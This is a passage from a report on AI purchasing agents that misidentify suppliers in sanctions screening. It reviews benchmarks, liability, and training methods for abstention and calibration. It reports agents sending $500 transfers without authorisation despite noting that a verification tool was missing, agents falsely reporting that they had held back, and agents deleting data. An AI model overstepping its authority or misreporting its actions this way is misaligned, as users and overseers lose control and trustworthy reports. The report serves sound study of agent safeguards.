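Most of the earlier agents stopped when they could see both records, but they were much less likely to stop when they saw one record and a count of two. Most could report the count correctly when asked, yet many still acted on the one record they could see. The three newest models opened the second record whenever a count showed that it existed, and never acted after opening it. This suggests that a purchasing agent built on one of them would not have skipped the other two firms at step 3.

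The newest models did no better than the others when the tool's output gave no sign of a second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any agent. If everything an agent can read is the same whether one record exists or two, it will act equally often in both cases until it asks the user something. A more cautious prompt can make it act less often, but the reduction applies to both cases.

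An assurance from the user may make the mistake more likely. When requests added that there was only one such record, 18 of the earlier agents still acted after a count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. Across a wider group of agents, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Agents were much better at checking claims about the record they were acting on. When the user wrongly said that a folder was empty and the tool counted one item in it, agents deleted the folder or took a similar action in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. So an engineer who writes that Corvane is "the only firm with that name" could make the agent less careful.

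The same study also tested longer conversations, using simulated customer-service tasks from the tau-bench benchmark. The benchmark's lookup tool returns the first customer whose name and postal code match. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postal code to 87 tasks. When the tool returned that customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning the match. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did so in about one in five of their conversations.

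A stricter lookup tool prevented these errors by returning no account until the user gave a matching street address. Agents completed 66.5% of the tasks with it, about the same as when there was only one customer. But the simulated user knew the address and told the truth, whereas a listed supplier calling itself Corvane could give the real Corvane's address.

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) measured how often agents choose the right action but apply it to the wrong target. Five models each attempted 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a product launch, under six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. The models never chose the wrong tool. Under the four methods that required them to pick a target, they picked the wrong one in 24% to 26% of runs.

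The figure was 20% for tasks in which people or things shared a name. It was zero for tasks with similar customer accounts, which most resemble the case of the two marine suppliers, but the 60 tasks were spread over eight conditions, so each had only a few. The results also don't show that agents prefer guessing to asking, because the agents were told to choose in all four methods.

The other two methods let an agent hold back unless one candidate was clearly the best. With these methods, agents never acted on the wrong target, but they completed only 32% and 26% of the tasks, compared with 74% when they acted directly. Most of the tasks they held back on had a single right answer. A manufacturer whose purchasing agent stopped that often would probably switch the safeguard off.

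*Knowing but Not Showing*, by Su and Cardie (2026), reports that models recognised when questions were ambiguous, including when several people shared a name, but rarely asked the user to clarify. The models in that study were answering questions, which is less risky than changing records or sending money.

### Evidence from other unclear tasks

Other experiments are only analogous, because they test uncertainty about files, systems or instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of software maintenance, with 32 versions of each request. Some versions named a unique target, and others used phrases such as "the old one" that could refer to several targets.

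Agents that acted hit a wrong target in 9.6% of runs when the request named a unique target, and in 75.1% when the request was vaguest. Yet they acted only slightly less often on the vaguest requests, in about 60% of runs compared with about 71% for the clearest. They were also almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared production system as when it would affect a contained one. If purchasing agents behave the same way, a larger payment will not by itself make them check the supplier more carefully.

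The software around the model also affected how often agents asked a question. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's own agent software and in 10.5% with another program. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference comes from whether the software gives the agent an obvious way to ask.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should complete and another in which a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

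The hardest pairs contained conflicting evidence, such as a file and an official register that gave different years for the same document. Models passed only 28% of these on average. The purchasing agent faces much the same problem when the invoice and the database give different countries.

In tasks where the warning appeared only after work had begun, the agent had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of the cases where it failed to stop. Some agents described the problem before going ahead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then sent $500 transfers without authorisation. The agents in these cases already had the information they needed, so better search results would not have helped.

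Liu and colleagues tested models from before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Newer models may do better, as they did when Zhao and colleagues showed them a count, but a count of two is a much clearer signal than a bank account in a slightly different name. None of these experiments measured whether an agent notices that kind of discrepancy in an invoice and stops.

Agents have already caused damage by acting on the wrong target. Ji and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's production database and backups. That mistake was about computer systems and did not involve sanctions.

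Public enforcement records are weak evidence of whether agents have breached sanctions in this way. In the Apple, Barclays and Bank of Scotland cases, authorities published the penalties roughly two to three years after the last payments. A breach by an agent in 2026 might therefore not become public until 2028 or 2029, and the penalty notice might not mention that an agent made the payment.

### How many mistakes to expect

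A rare error can become likely when agents handle many payees. Suppose a large company's agents review 10,000 new payees a month, one in 5,000 is a listed party, and the whole process misses 25% of them. On average, two listed parties apply each month and the agents approve 0.5 of them, or six a year. If the misses are independent, the chance of approving at least one is 39% in any month and over 99% in a year.

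The number of prohibited payments grows faster. If the company pays every approved supplier once a month and never discovers its mistakes, it will make about 39 payments to listed parties in the first year. In the United States, each payment could count as a separate violation.

The 25% miss rate matches the more likely reading of the FCA's results for slightly altered names, but the one-in-5,000 rate is an assumption that heavily affects the answer. The UAE central bank's search, which could find only near-exact names, gave a rate of about one in 800,000. At that rate, the same company would miss one listed party about every 27 years. But a company that buys ship parts through foreign middlemen may meet far more listed parties than an ordinary bank.

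### Mistakes that repeat across copies of a model

A company may run hundreds of copies of the same agent. They share a model, and usually instructions and tools, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the model misreads an empty reply as clearance, or does badly with names in a particular script, every copy is likely to do the same. Other mistakes depend on chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy might stop at a discrepancy that another ignores.

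Using a second copy of a model to check the first helps a company only if the two make different mistakes. If each copy misses a random 25% of listed parties, both will miss the same one only about 6% of the time, and expected misses fall from six a year to 1.5. If both copies miss the same 25%, the second catches nothing the first missed. Shared weaknesses can also cause errors to cluster. If 20 listed Russian suppliers apply in one month, a model that misses 25% at random would let through about five, while one that cannot match Cyrillic names might let through all 20.

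In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 acted in all 80 runs when the tool hid the second record, and in none when the tool counted it. Switching to GPT-6 astra, another company's model, would not have helped much, because it acted in 96% of runs when the record was hidden. Errors that come from the search tool can therefore repeat across different models as well as across copies of the same one.

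Mistakes also spread through a shared supplier file. Once the purchasing agent has saved Korvan's bank account under Corvane's name, any agent that uses the file will get the wrong account, even one that would have caught the error in the original invoice.

### Who checks whom when an agent pays

Much of the new payment technology is designed to show that an agent has permission to spend someone's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed instructions from the user, called mandates (*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, 2025). Another protocol, KYAPay, combines verified facts about an agent's identity with payment information in a single digital token. This lets an agent sign up for a new service and pay for it in one step (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025).

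Banks and card companies call such checks "know your agent", after the "know your customer" rules for banks. Zhuoqun Bian, an executive at the Chinese payments group Ant, summarised the questions as who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). Ant's international payments company announced in September 2026 that it had begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a way for different payment systems to recognise trusted agents.

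*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes also checking what the agent can do, what its owner permits it to do, and who can pause it or dispute its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that companies should refuse to deal with customers' unregistered agents. These checks protect against impostors and agents that exceed their instructions, but the manufacturer's purchasing agent would pass them all because it is genuine and has permission to pay its suppliers.

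The payee gets less attention in these schemes, and the older checks on it depend on information that may be wrong.

| Who checks | Whom it checks | What it could miss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's agents | The supplier | They have matched the invoice to the wrong company |
| The manufacturer's bank | Its customer, and the names in the payment | The payment names Corvane, so the bank screens Corvane |
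| Korvan's bank | Its customer, Korvan | It may be in a country that does not apply the same sanctions |
| A "know your agent" service | The purchasing agent and its owner | It does not investigate the supplier |

*How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that US rules require a bank to have procedures that let it form a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity. But the payee is usually another bank's customer, so the manufacturer's bank may know only the name and account number that the agent entered.

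Payments on a blockchain can carry even less information, because they need only the address of a digital wallet. Some companies try to identify who controls an address by tracing the money that passes through it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that checking a digital key or account establishes access but not who is responsible for it. Even if Korvan had its own agent with a valid credential, the manufacturer would still need to know who owned Korvan and whether any owner was on a list.

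### Who answers for the payment

The manufacturer is the most likely target of a sanctions regulator because it made the payment. Strict civil liability in the United States and Britain applies whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial regulators likewise want institutions to remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and are concerned about how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

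A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned negligent advice about fares, so it is not a precedent for sanctions, but a regulator would probably find the same argument just as weak.

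The engineer who made the request can in principle be personally liable if they are a US citizen. Prosecution would be unlikely if they had innocently given an ambiguous name, but the risk would be much greater if they had told the agent to ignore the mismatched account. A sole trader who uses an agent is both the user and the business, and so carries both kinds of liability.

The model's developer is usually further from the transaction. It may have sold general access to the model without knowing that the manufacturer would use it to approve suppliers. The manufacturer might be able to sue the developer for breach of contract or negligence, depending on what the developer had promised, but a lawsuit would not cancel the regulator's penalty. A developer that also operates the payment service faces much greater legal risk because it handles the prohibited payment itself.

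Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Zhao and colleagues quote a standard American summary of it, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act. A human buyer who saw three similar firms and picked one without asking might therefore have exceeded the employer's instructions. This could matter in a dispute between employer and buyer, but it would not undo the payment to Korvan.

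### Law-following AI and factual mistakes

Some legal scholars want to place duties on agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad range of laws, even when their users tell them not to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever doing so serves their users' interests. Under the proposal, agents would have legal duties but no rights, and their developers and users would remain responsible for making them comply.

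The proposal mainly concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the law on civil wrongs. They are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond that, so it might not cover a private manufacturer's civil duties under sanctions law.

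*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on intention or knowledge, which are hard to apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions. For example, the law could treat an agent as knowing anything that someone had entered into it while it was working, or ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harmful result. Strict civil liability for sanctions breaches largely avoids the problem.

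A disposition to obey the law would help most if the agent recognised that a payment might be illegal but was under pressure to make it anyway. Suppose the engineer replied to the question about Korvan's account, "Just pay it, we need the parts." A henchman might comply if it thought nobody would find out, while a law-following agent should refuse or escalate.

The disposition could also help when the agent notices a discrepancy itself. The purchasing agent's own notes included the name on the account, so under the first test it "knew" about the mismatch. A reasonable buyer with the same notes would probably have asked about the mismatch before paying. An agent that treated careful checking as part of obeying the law would do the same, though the tests above show agents often go ahead after noticing a warning.

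If the database had shown only Corvane and the invoice had matched, an agent committed to obeying sanctions law and one indifferent to it would both have paid, because neither would have had any reason to suspect Korvan. Similarly, an agent that mistakes an empty screening reply for clearance will think it has complied.

Splitting the work between two agents creates another difficulty. The payment agent never received the note about the bank account, so under the first test it did not know about the mismatch. Even if both agents were strongly disposed to obey the law, the company could still make a prohibited payment because the relevant fact never reached the payment agent.

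A law-following agent also can't refuse every payment that might be illegal. With the figures used above, about one in 20,000 payees who pass screening would still be a listed party, so an agent that accepted no risk would never pay anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such agents should sometimes take actions that may turn out to be illegal. The agent so needs a reasonable estimate of the risk as well as a commitment to the law. If it estimated a 0.1% chance that it had the wrong firm when the evidence supported 30%, it would probably pay Korvan, however strongly it was disposed to obey the law.

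## Training an agent to recognise and flag an uncertain identity

An agent that isn't sure who a supplier is can proceed with the payment, gather another identifier, escalate, or refuse to pay. The best choice depends on how likely the supplier is to be a listed party and on how serious each mistake would be. Training can improve this choice, but sanctions work needs much finer judgements of risk than the published training methods have produced.

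### The four actions

In the purchase from Corvane Marine Supply, each action would be right in different circumstances:

- **Proceed** if the registration number and the bank account both belong to Corvane Marine Supply Ltd, and screening that company finds nothing.
- **Gather another identifier** if the invoice gives no registration number but the supplier or an official register could provide one.
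- **Escalate** if the account is still in the name "Korvan Marine" after the agent has checked everything it can reach.
- **Stop** if the registration number matches Korvan's entry on the sanctions list.

To escalate properly, the agent has to hold the payment and tell someone what is missing. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but never clearly said that it was declining or needed more information. In another 2.6%, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had held back. A purchasing agent that did this would leave a record of a held payment even though it had already sent the money.

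### When a review is worth its cost

The simplest rule compares two costs. If p is the probability that the payee is a listed party, the agent should escalate when:

p × cost of a miss > cost of a review

Suppose a miss costs $200,000 and a review costs $20. The first figure lies between OFAC's non-egregious and egregious base penalties for the $40,000 payment described earlier. With these figures, the agent should escalate whenever p is above 20 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 10,000.

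If there is a 15% chance that the invoice came from Korvan, paying it has an expected cost of $30,000. Even if the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $200, ten times the price of a review.

One more identifier is sometimes enough to bring a case below the threshold. If a payee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a listed person, and a checked passport gives a conflicting date of birth, the chance falls to about 1 in 33,000 and the agent can proceed. But the customer in the earlier example who shared a common surname and date of birth with a listed person had a 16% chance of being that person. A conflicting national identity number would lower that chance only to about 1 in 270, so the agent would still have to escalate.

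The rule assumes that reviewers catch every listed party and that delays cost nothing. If reviewers caught 80% of listed parties and each delay cost the company $30, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3,200. Following the rule also doesn't make a prohibited payment lawful, so an agent that has identified a listed party must stop the payment, however small the likely penalty.

### Why confidence to the nearest percent is too coarse

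An agent whose estimates are accurate only to the nearest percent can't apply this rule unaided. It would report any risk below 0.5% as 0%, even though 0.5% is 50 times the threshold. If 10,000 payees each had a 0.4% chance of being a listed party, the agent would report 0% for each and pay them all. About 40 would be listed parties, and paying them would lead to $8 million in costs, while reviewing all 10,000 payees would have cost $200,000.

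A firm would also need a lot of data to check whether an agent's finer estimates were right. If none of the payees an agent clears turns out to be a listed party, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the number cleared. The firm would need about 30,000 cleared payees, all with known identities and none listed, to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Base rates can supply much of the missing precision. In the previous section's example, about one in 20,000 of the payees who passed screening was a listed party. This rate is below the threshold, and obtaining it didn't require a model to estimate such a small number. The model can output findings such as whether two registration numbers agree, and ordinary software can combine them with the base rate.

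### Why ordinary training encourages guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading. If an agent has a 30% chance of picking the right supplier from three similar firms, it can expect 0.3 points for picking one and none for asking. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

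Models are especially likely to invent identifiers, because identifiers follow no pattern a model could learn. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A screening agent should therefore take dates of birth and registration numbers from records, never from memory. Access to a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search is inconclusive, a guess still scores better than admitting uncertainty.

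Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above t. For a target of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. For the sanctions rule, the target is 99.99% and the deduction is 9,999 points. The dollar figures have the same ratio, since clearing a listed payee costs $199,980 more than reviewing it, and clearing an innocent one saves a $20 review.

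Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical for general tests to base penalties on real harm, because the harm varies with the task and the user. A firm training an agent for one job can estimate that harm itself. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new grading, so they explain the incentive but do not show how much the remedy would help.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence consistent with this explanation in *AbstentionBench*. They gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer because of missing details, false premises or other problems. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Larger versions of Meta's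 Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

They also followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as one would expect from the argument about grading. The reasoning models often wrote that they were uncertain, then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

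*AbstentionBench* tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, on questions rather than actions. In the newer test described in the previous section, Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in agents. On average, the agents passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. An agent that passed one version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to pass the other.

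Newer models were not always more careful. Between generations, the ability to hold back improved by 13 percentage points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. Developers therefore can't rely on general improvements in ability to fix the problem and need to train for restraint separately.

### Examples of abstaining

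The most direct method is supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the right response to labelled cases. In some of these cases, the right response would be "I can't tell which company this is, so I have held the payment."

The training cases need to cover each kind of uncertainty. Supervised training made Tülu 3 better at declining to answer most kinds of unanswerable question, but sharply worse when the question left out a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. A purchasing agent is missing a necessary detail whenever an invoice lacks a registration number. If it were trained only on record pairs with a known answer, it would have no examples of declining to decide.

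Prompting an agent takes fewer resources than training it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing in the prompt when a model should abstain made it abstain more often, with little unnecessary abstention. They doubt that this fixes the model's underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning has the model try many answers and strengthens those that earn a high reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then calculate:

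reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an agent matches an invoice to Corvane Marine Supply Ltd and has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70% confidence, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average reward of 0.49. If it states 100%, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40. Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right.

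Suppose the agent clears a payee who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a listed party. The risk is ten times the threshold, so the agent should have escalated. But because the loss is the square of the error, stating 100% confidence instead of the correct 99.9% reduces its average reward by only one millionth of a point. The formula therefore gives the model almost no incentive to learn the difference between 99.9% and 100%, which is the distinction that matters most in sanctions work.

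A logarithmic score would penalise such errors much more heavily, but Damani and colleagues show that it can't simply replace the squared term. Its penalties have no limit, so a model could score better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions, sometimes removing the paragraphs that contained the answer. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

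An error of 0.03 is three percentage points, or 300 times the sanctions threshold. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21. The model's confidences in contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%. A purchasing agent with the same fault might be 80% confident in one run that an invoice came from Corvane, and 80% confident in another that it came from Korvan.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 solutions with written analyses of uncertainty. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because learning from the new examples weakened older skills. A developer who trains a purchasing agent to flag uncertain identities should therefore check that it can still do the rest of its job.

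### Learning to ask a useful question

An agent that abstains still has to find out what it needs to know. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 software and database tasks. They removed essential details or made them ambiguous or contradictory, leaving three to five gaps in each task. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

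Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing details. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. No model completed more than 9.4% of the software tasks when it had to ask.

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by combining the share of gaps that it resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four gaps out of five scores 14.5% if it asks 50 questions and 80% if it asks five. They report that rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and that the gains carried over between software and database work. The skill therefore seems at least partly general, though nobody has shown that it carries over to checking suppliers.

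Agents also had to investigate before they could ask useful questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the written request. A purchasing agent likewise can't know that it needs a registration number until it has seen that two firms have similar names. Its training should include searching and opening records as well as answering messages.

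The simulated colleague always told the truth, whereas a listed supplier may lie. If the agent asks, "Are you the Corvane Marine Supply in our database?", Korvan can say yes. The agent would do better to ask for a registration number and look it up in the official register. Since Korvan could give the real Corvane's number, the agent would also need to confirm that the bank account belongs to the company with that number.

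### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an escalation threshold from past cases and gives a mathematical limit on the miss rate. It doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Collect true matches that the developer did not use to train the model, such as 999 records of listed parties under various spellings.
2. Have the model give each record a suspicion score.
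3. Sort the scores and choose the tenth lowest as the threshold.
4. Escalate every new case that scores at or above it.

If a new listed party comes from the same mixture of cases as the 999 past matches, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. With n past matches, setting the threshold at the kth-lowest score limits the chance of a miss to k ÷ (n + 1). The lowest possible limit with 999 matches is therefore 0.1%.

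Combining this limit with a base rate gives an estimate of the average risk among cleared cases. Suppose 1.3% of alerts concern real listed parties and the agent misses at most 0.5% of them. If it clears nearly all the innocent people, about one in 15,000 of those it clears will be a listed party. Because this is an average, some cleared cases may be riskier than the 1 in 10,000 threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that past and future matches could swap places without changing the statistics. That assumption fails if a government lists many people from a new region, the developer updates the model, or listed parties learn which disguises work. The guarantee also does not cover how many innocent people the agent will escalate, and a weak model might meet the limit only by escalating almost everyone.

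An agent can also meet a 1% limit on missed matches overall while missing far more in a small group. If 97% of matches have names in Latin letters and the agent misses 0.4% of them, it can miss 20% of the remaining 3% and still average just under 1%. A separate threshold for each script would prevent this, but guaranteeing a 1% limit would then require at least 99 known matches in every script. The guarantee also doesn't cover listed parties that the candidate search never finds.

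### An agent that learned from compliance staff

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance*, tested a name-screening agent called ARIA on real cases from TikTok Pay, TikTok's payment service. The test used 11,846 cases in chronological order, each pairing a customer with a watchlist entry. Only 156 were true matches. ARIA handles each case in five steps:

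1. It decides whether the customer matches the entry and gives its reasons.
2. It answers set questions about that decision, such as what it assumed and whether it knows the relevant rules.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If its confidence is moderate or low, and it has not used up its allowance of questions, it asks a compliance expert for the answer, a rule or an explanation.
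5. It saves the expert's guidance with the date and marks any older guidance that the new advice replaces.

The agent improves because it can look up the saved guidance in later cases; the underlying model doesn't change. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Questions allowed | True matches missed, out of 156 | Innocent customers correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without ARIA) | 46 | 65% |
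| 100 | 26 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 80% |
| No limit (ARIA asked 3,121) | 9 | 88% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the experts' help, not from ARIA's choice of when to ask. With 1,000 questions, GPT-4o missed 22 matches when it asked about randomly chosen cases, 20 when it asked about cases in which its confidence was low, and 17 when it used ARIA's full method. ARIA also missed fewer matches when experts could explain their answers than when they could give only the answer (26 versus 32, with 100 questions).

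ARIA still fell short of the escalation rule. With no limit on questions, it missed nine true matches among the roughly 10,300 customers it cleared, or about one in 1,150. At the costs assumed earlier, those misses would cost $1.8 million, while reviewing everyone it cleared would cost about $206,000. ARIA could have asked about any case where it lacked high confidence, so it was probably too confident about most of the nine. The watchlist also seems to include people listed for their public positions, so some of the misses might not have been sanctions breaches.

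He and colleagues report that staff took about 12 minutes to review a case from scratch, while ARIA with 1,000 questions took 0.23 minutes. They give the staff a perfect score, probably because staff decisions supplied the correct answers. They warn that ARIA depends on the quality of its experts. If an expert wrongly told it to ignore differences in registration numbers, the saved advice could cause mistakes in many later cases.

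### A training set for uncertain identities

The design below is a proposal that combines the findings above. Nobody has tested it.

A developer could start with the OpenSanctions pairs. Smith and colleagues report that analysts judged about 328,000 of them to be matches and 173,000 to be non-matches. The non-matches include 81,000 pairs of different people with similar records. The licence bars commercial use, so a company would have to get permission or build its own pairs from public lists. The developer should leave out the automatically merged pairs.

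Every pair in that data has a definite answer, but the developer can create uncertain cases by deleting identifiers from some pairs, much as Kirichenko and colleagues removed necessary facts from mathematics problems. The developer can also follow Liu and colleagues' paired design and give each case a twin with one changed fact and a different right action.

| Type of case | First version | Twin |
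|---|---|---|
| True variant | The name resembles a listed company's, but the registration number and bank account belong to an unlisted one. Proceed. | The number belongs to the listed company. Stop. |
| Namesake | A customer shares a listed person's rare surname, but a checked passport gives a conflicting date of birth. Proceed. | The conflicting date comes from an online profile linked only by name. Gather another identifier. |
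| Missing identifier | The invoice has no registration number, but the supplier can provide one. Gather it. | The supplier doesn't reply and the register is unavailable. Escalate. |
| Unknown owner | A listed person owns 20%, unlisted people own 65%, and 15% is unknown. Proceed under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule if nothing else suggests a hidden owner. | The listed person owns 40%, and the supplier won't identify the owners of the unknown 15%. Escalate. |

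The agent's reward is the cost of its action, shown as a negative number. The figures are again assumptions.

| Action | Payee is a listed party or blocked through its owners | Payee is neither |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −$200,000 | $0 |
| Gather another identifier | −$1, then choose again | −$1, then choose again |
| Escalate | −$20 | −$20 |
| Stop | $0 | −$500 |

With these rewards, the agent does best to proceed when the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and to stop when it is above 96%. Between those points, it should ask for another identifier if that has more than about a 1 in 20 chance of settling the case, and otherwise escalate. The $1 charge discourages questions that are unlikely to change the decision.

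The developer knows how often each type of case involves a listed party, so it can base the agent's reward on the average cost of each choice rather than on the outcome of each case. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 and paying a listed party costs $200,000, paying always earns −$200, while escalating earns −$20. Rewarding the agent for individual outcomes would teach it badly, because paying would turn out well about 999 times in 1,000.

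If half the training cases involve listed parties but only one real payee in 5,000 is listed, the agent will learn to be far too suspicious. Most cases should therefore involve ordinary suppliers, or each case should state the base rate so that the agent learns to use it.

The reward should also depend on what the agent did. If it pays and then reports that it escalated, it should receive the reward for paying. If it stops without explanation, it should receive the reward for stopping, which is −$500 when the supplier is innocent.

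Before training, the developer should check the data by running a simple rule that ought to make no mistakes on it. Huyut found the faulty dates of birth in the Turkish study this way. Keeping all of each listed person's records in either the training set or the test set would stop the agent from passing the test by remembering names.

### The cost of too much caution

An agent that escalates everything creates too much review work to be useful. In Huyut's simulated bank, escalating every alert sent 136 innocent customers to review for every 1,000 screened, which is about 27 hours of work at 12 minutes each. The simple date rule described earlier cut the number of innocent customers sent to review to 24. A real bank would have far fewer namesakes, so the workload would normally be smaller.

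The reward table discourages needless reviews, but only by a small margin. Paying someone with a 1 in 20,000 risk has an expected cost of $10, while a review costs $20. If a miss cost $500,000, any risk above 1 in 25,000 would justify a review, and the cheapest policy would be to review everyone. The firm could instead improve its screening, because halving the miss rate would roughly halve the risk from every payee who passes.

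A more serious objection is that the rule includes only the company's costs and leaves out those of innocent people with common names. In the example with the common surname, about five innocent people matched for every listed one, and all of the innocent people would face a delay. The developer could add their costs to the table. Valuing each innocent person's delay at $100 would raise the threshold to about 1 in 1,700, but the agent would then miss more listed people. A better solution would be to save the identifier that cleared someone, so that they don't have to prove the same thing before every payment.

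Frequent escalation also tires reviewers. If they caught only half the listed parties sent to them, each review would be worth half as much, and the threshold for escalation would double to 1 in 5,000. The threshold an agent is trained to use therefore depends on how well the human review works.

Finally, an agent that learns how confident to be about names in one script may be wrongly confident about names in another. Gopal and colleagues' small model needed a different threshold for names in Devanagari. An agent trained on the OpenSanctions pairs, which contain few non-Latin names, could have the same problem. The developer should keep some scripts out of training to test whether the agent is still cautious with unfamiliar ones, and should measure misses and false alerts separately for each script. Where there are too few labelled names to set a reliable threshold, the agent should escalate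 more readily. The resulting delays would fall mainly on innocent people whose names are in those scripts, so there is good reason to collect the missing examples before using the agent there.

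## Checks outside the model before an agent acts

Training makes an agent more likely to check a supplier properly, but parts of the check don't need a model's judgement. Code can compare two dates without error, and only a bank knows whose name is on an account. The table shows how to divide the work for a payment like the one to Corvane Marine Supply.

| Question | What should settle it |
|---|---|
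| Has anyone screened this payee against a current list? | The payment tool |
| Do two registration numbers or dates of birth agree? | A fixed rule |
| Do listed owners' stakes add up to 50%? | Ordinary arithmetic |
| Does the account belong to the company on the invoice? | The bank that holds the account |
| Could two different spellings be the same name? | The model, with doubtful cases going to a person |

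### A payment tool that does its own screening

A firm can tell its agent to screen every supplier, but the agent may forget, screen the wrong company or misread the reply. Building the screening into the payment tool removes that dependence. The agent would give the tool a supplier's record number, the invoice and an amount. The tool would then do the following:

1. Look up the supplier's legal name, country, registration number and bank account in the firm's supplier file, and compare them with the invoice. Any conflict holds the payment.
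2. Send every name involved to the screening service, including the name on the bank account, at a threshold that the agent can't change.
3. Continue only if the service confirms that it processed each name against a current list. An error or a missing reply holds the payment.
4. Hold the payment if the service returns a possible match, until a reviewer clears it.
5. Pay only the account it has just checked, and repeat the check before the next payment.

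In the earlier example, the tool would have found the difference in country at step 1 and screened "Korvan Marine" at step 2. The payment would not have depended on one agent passing its doubts to another.

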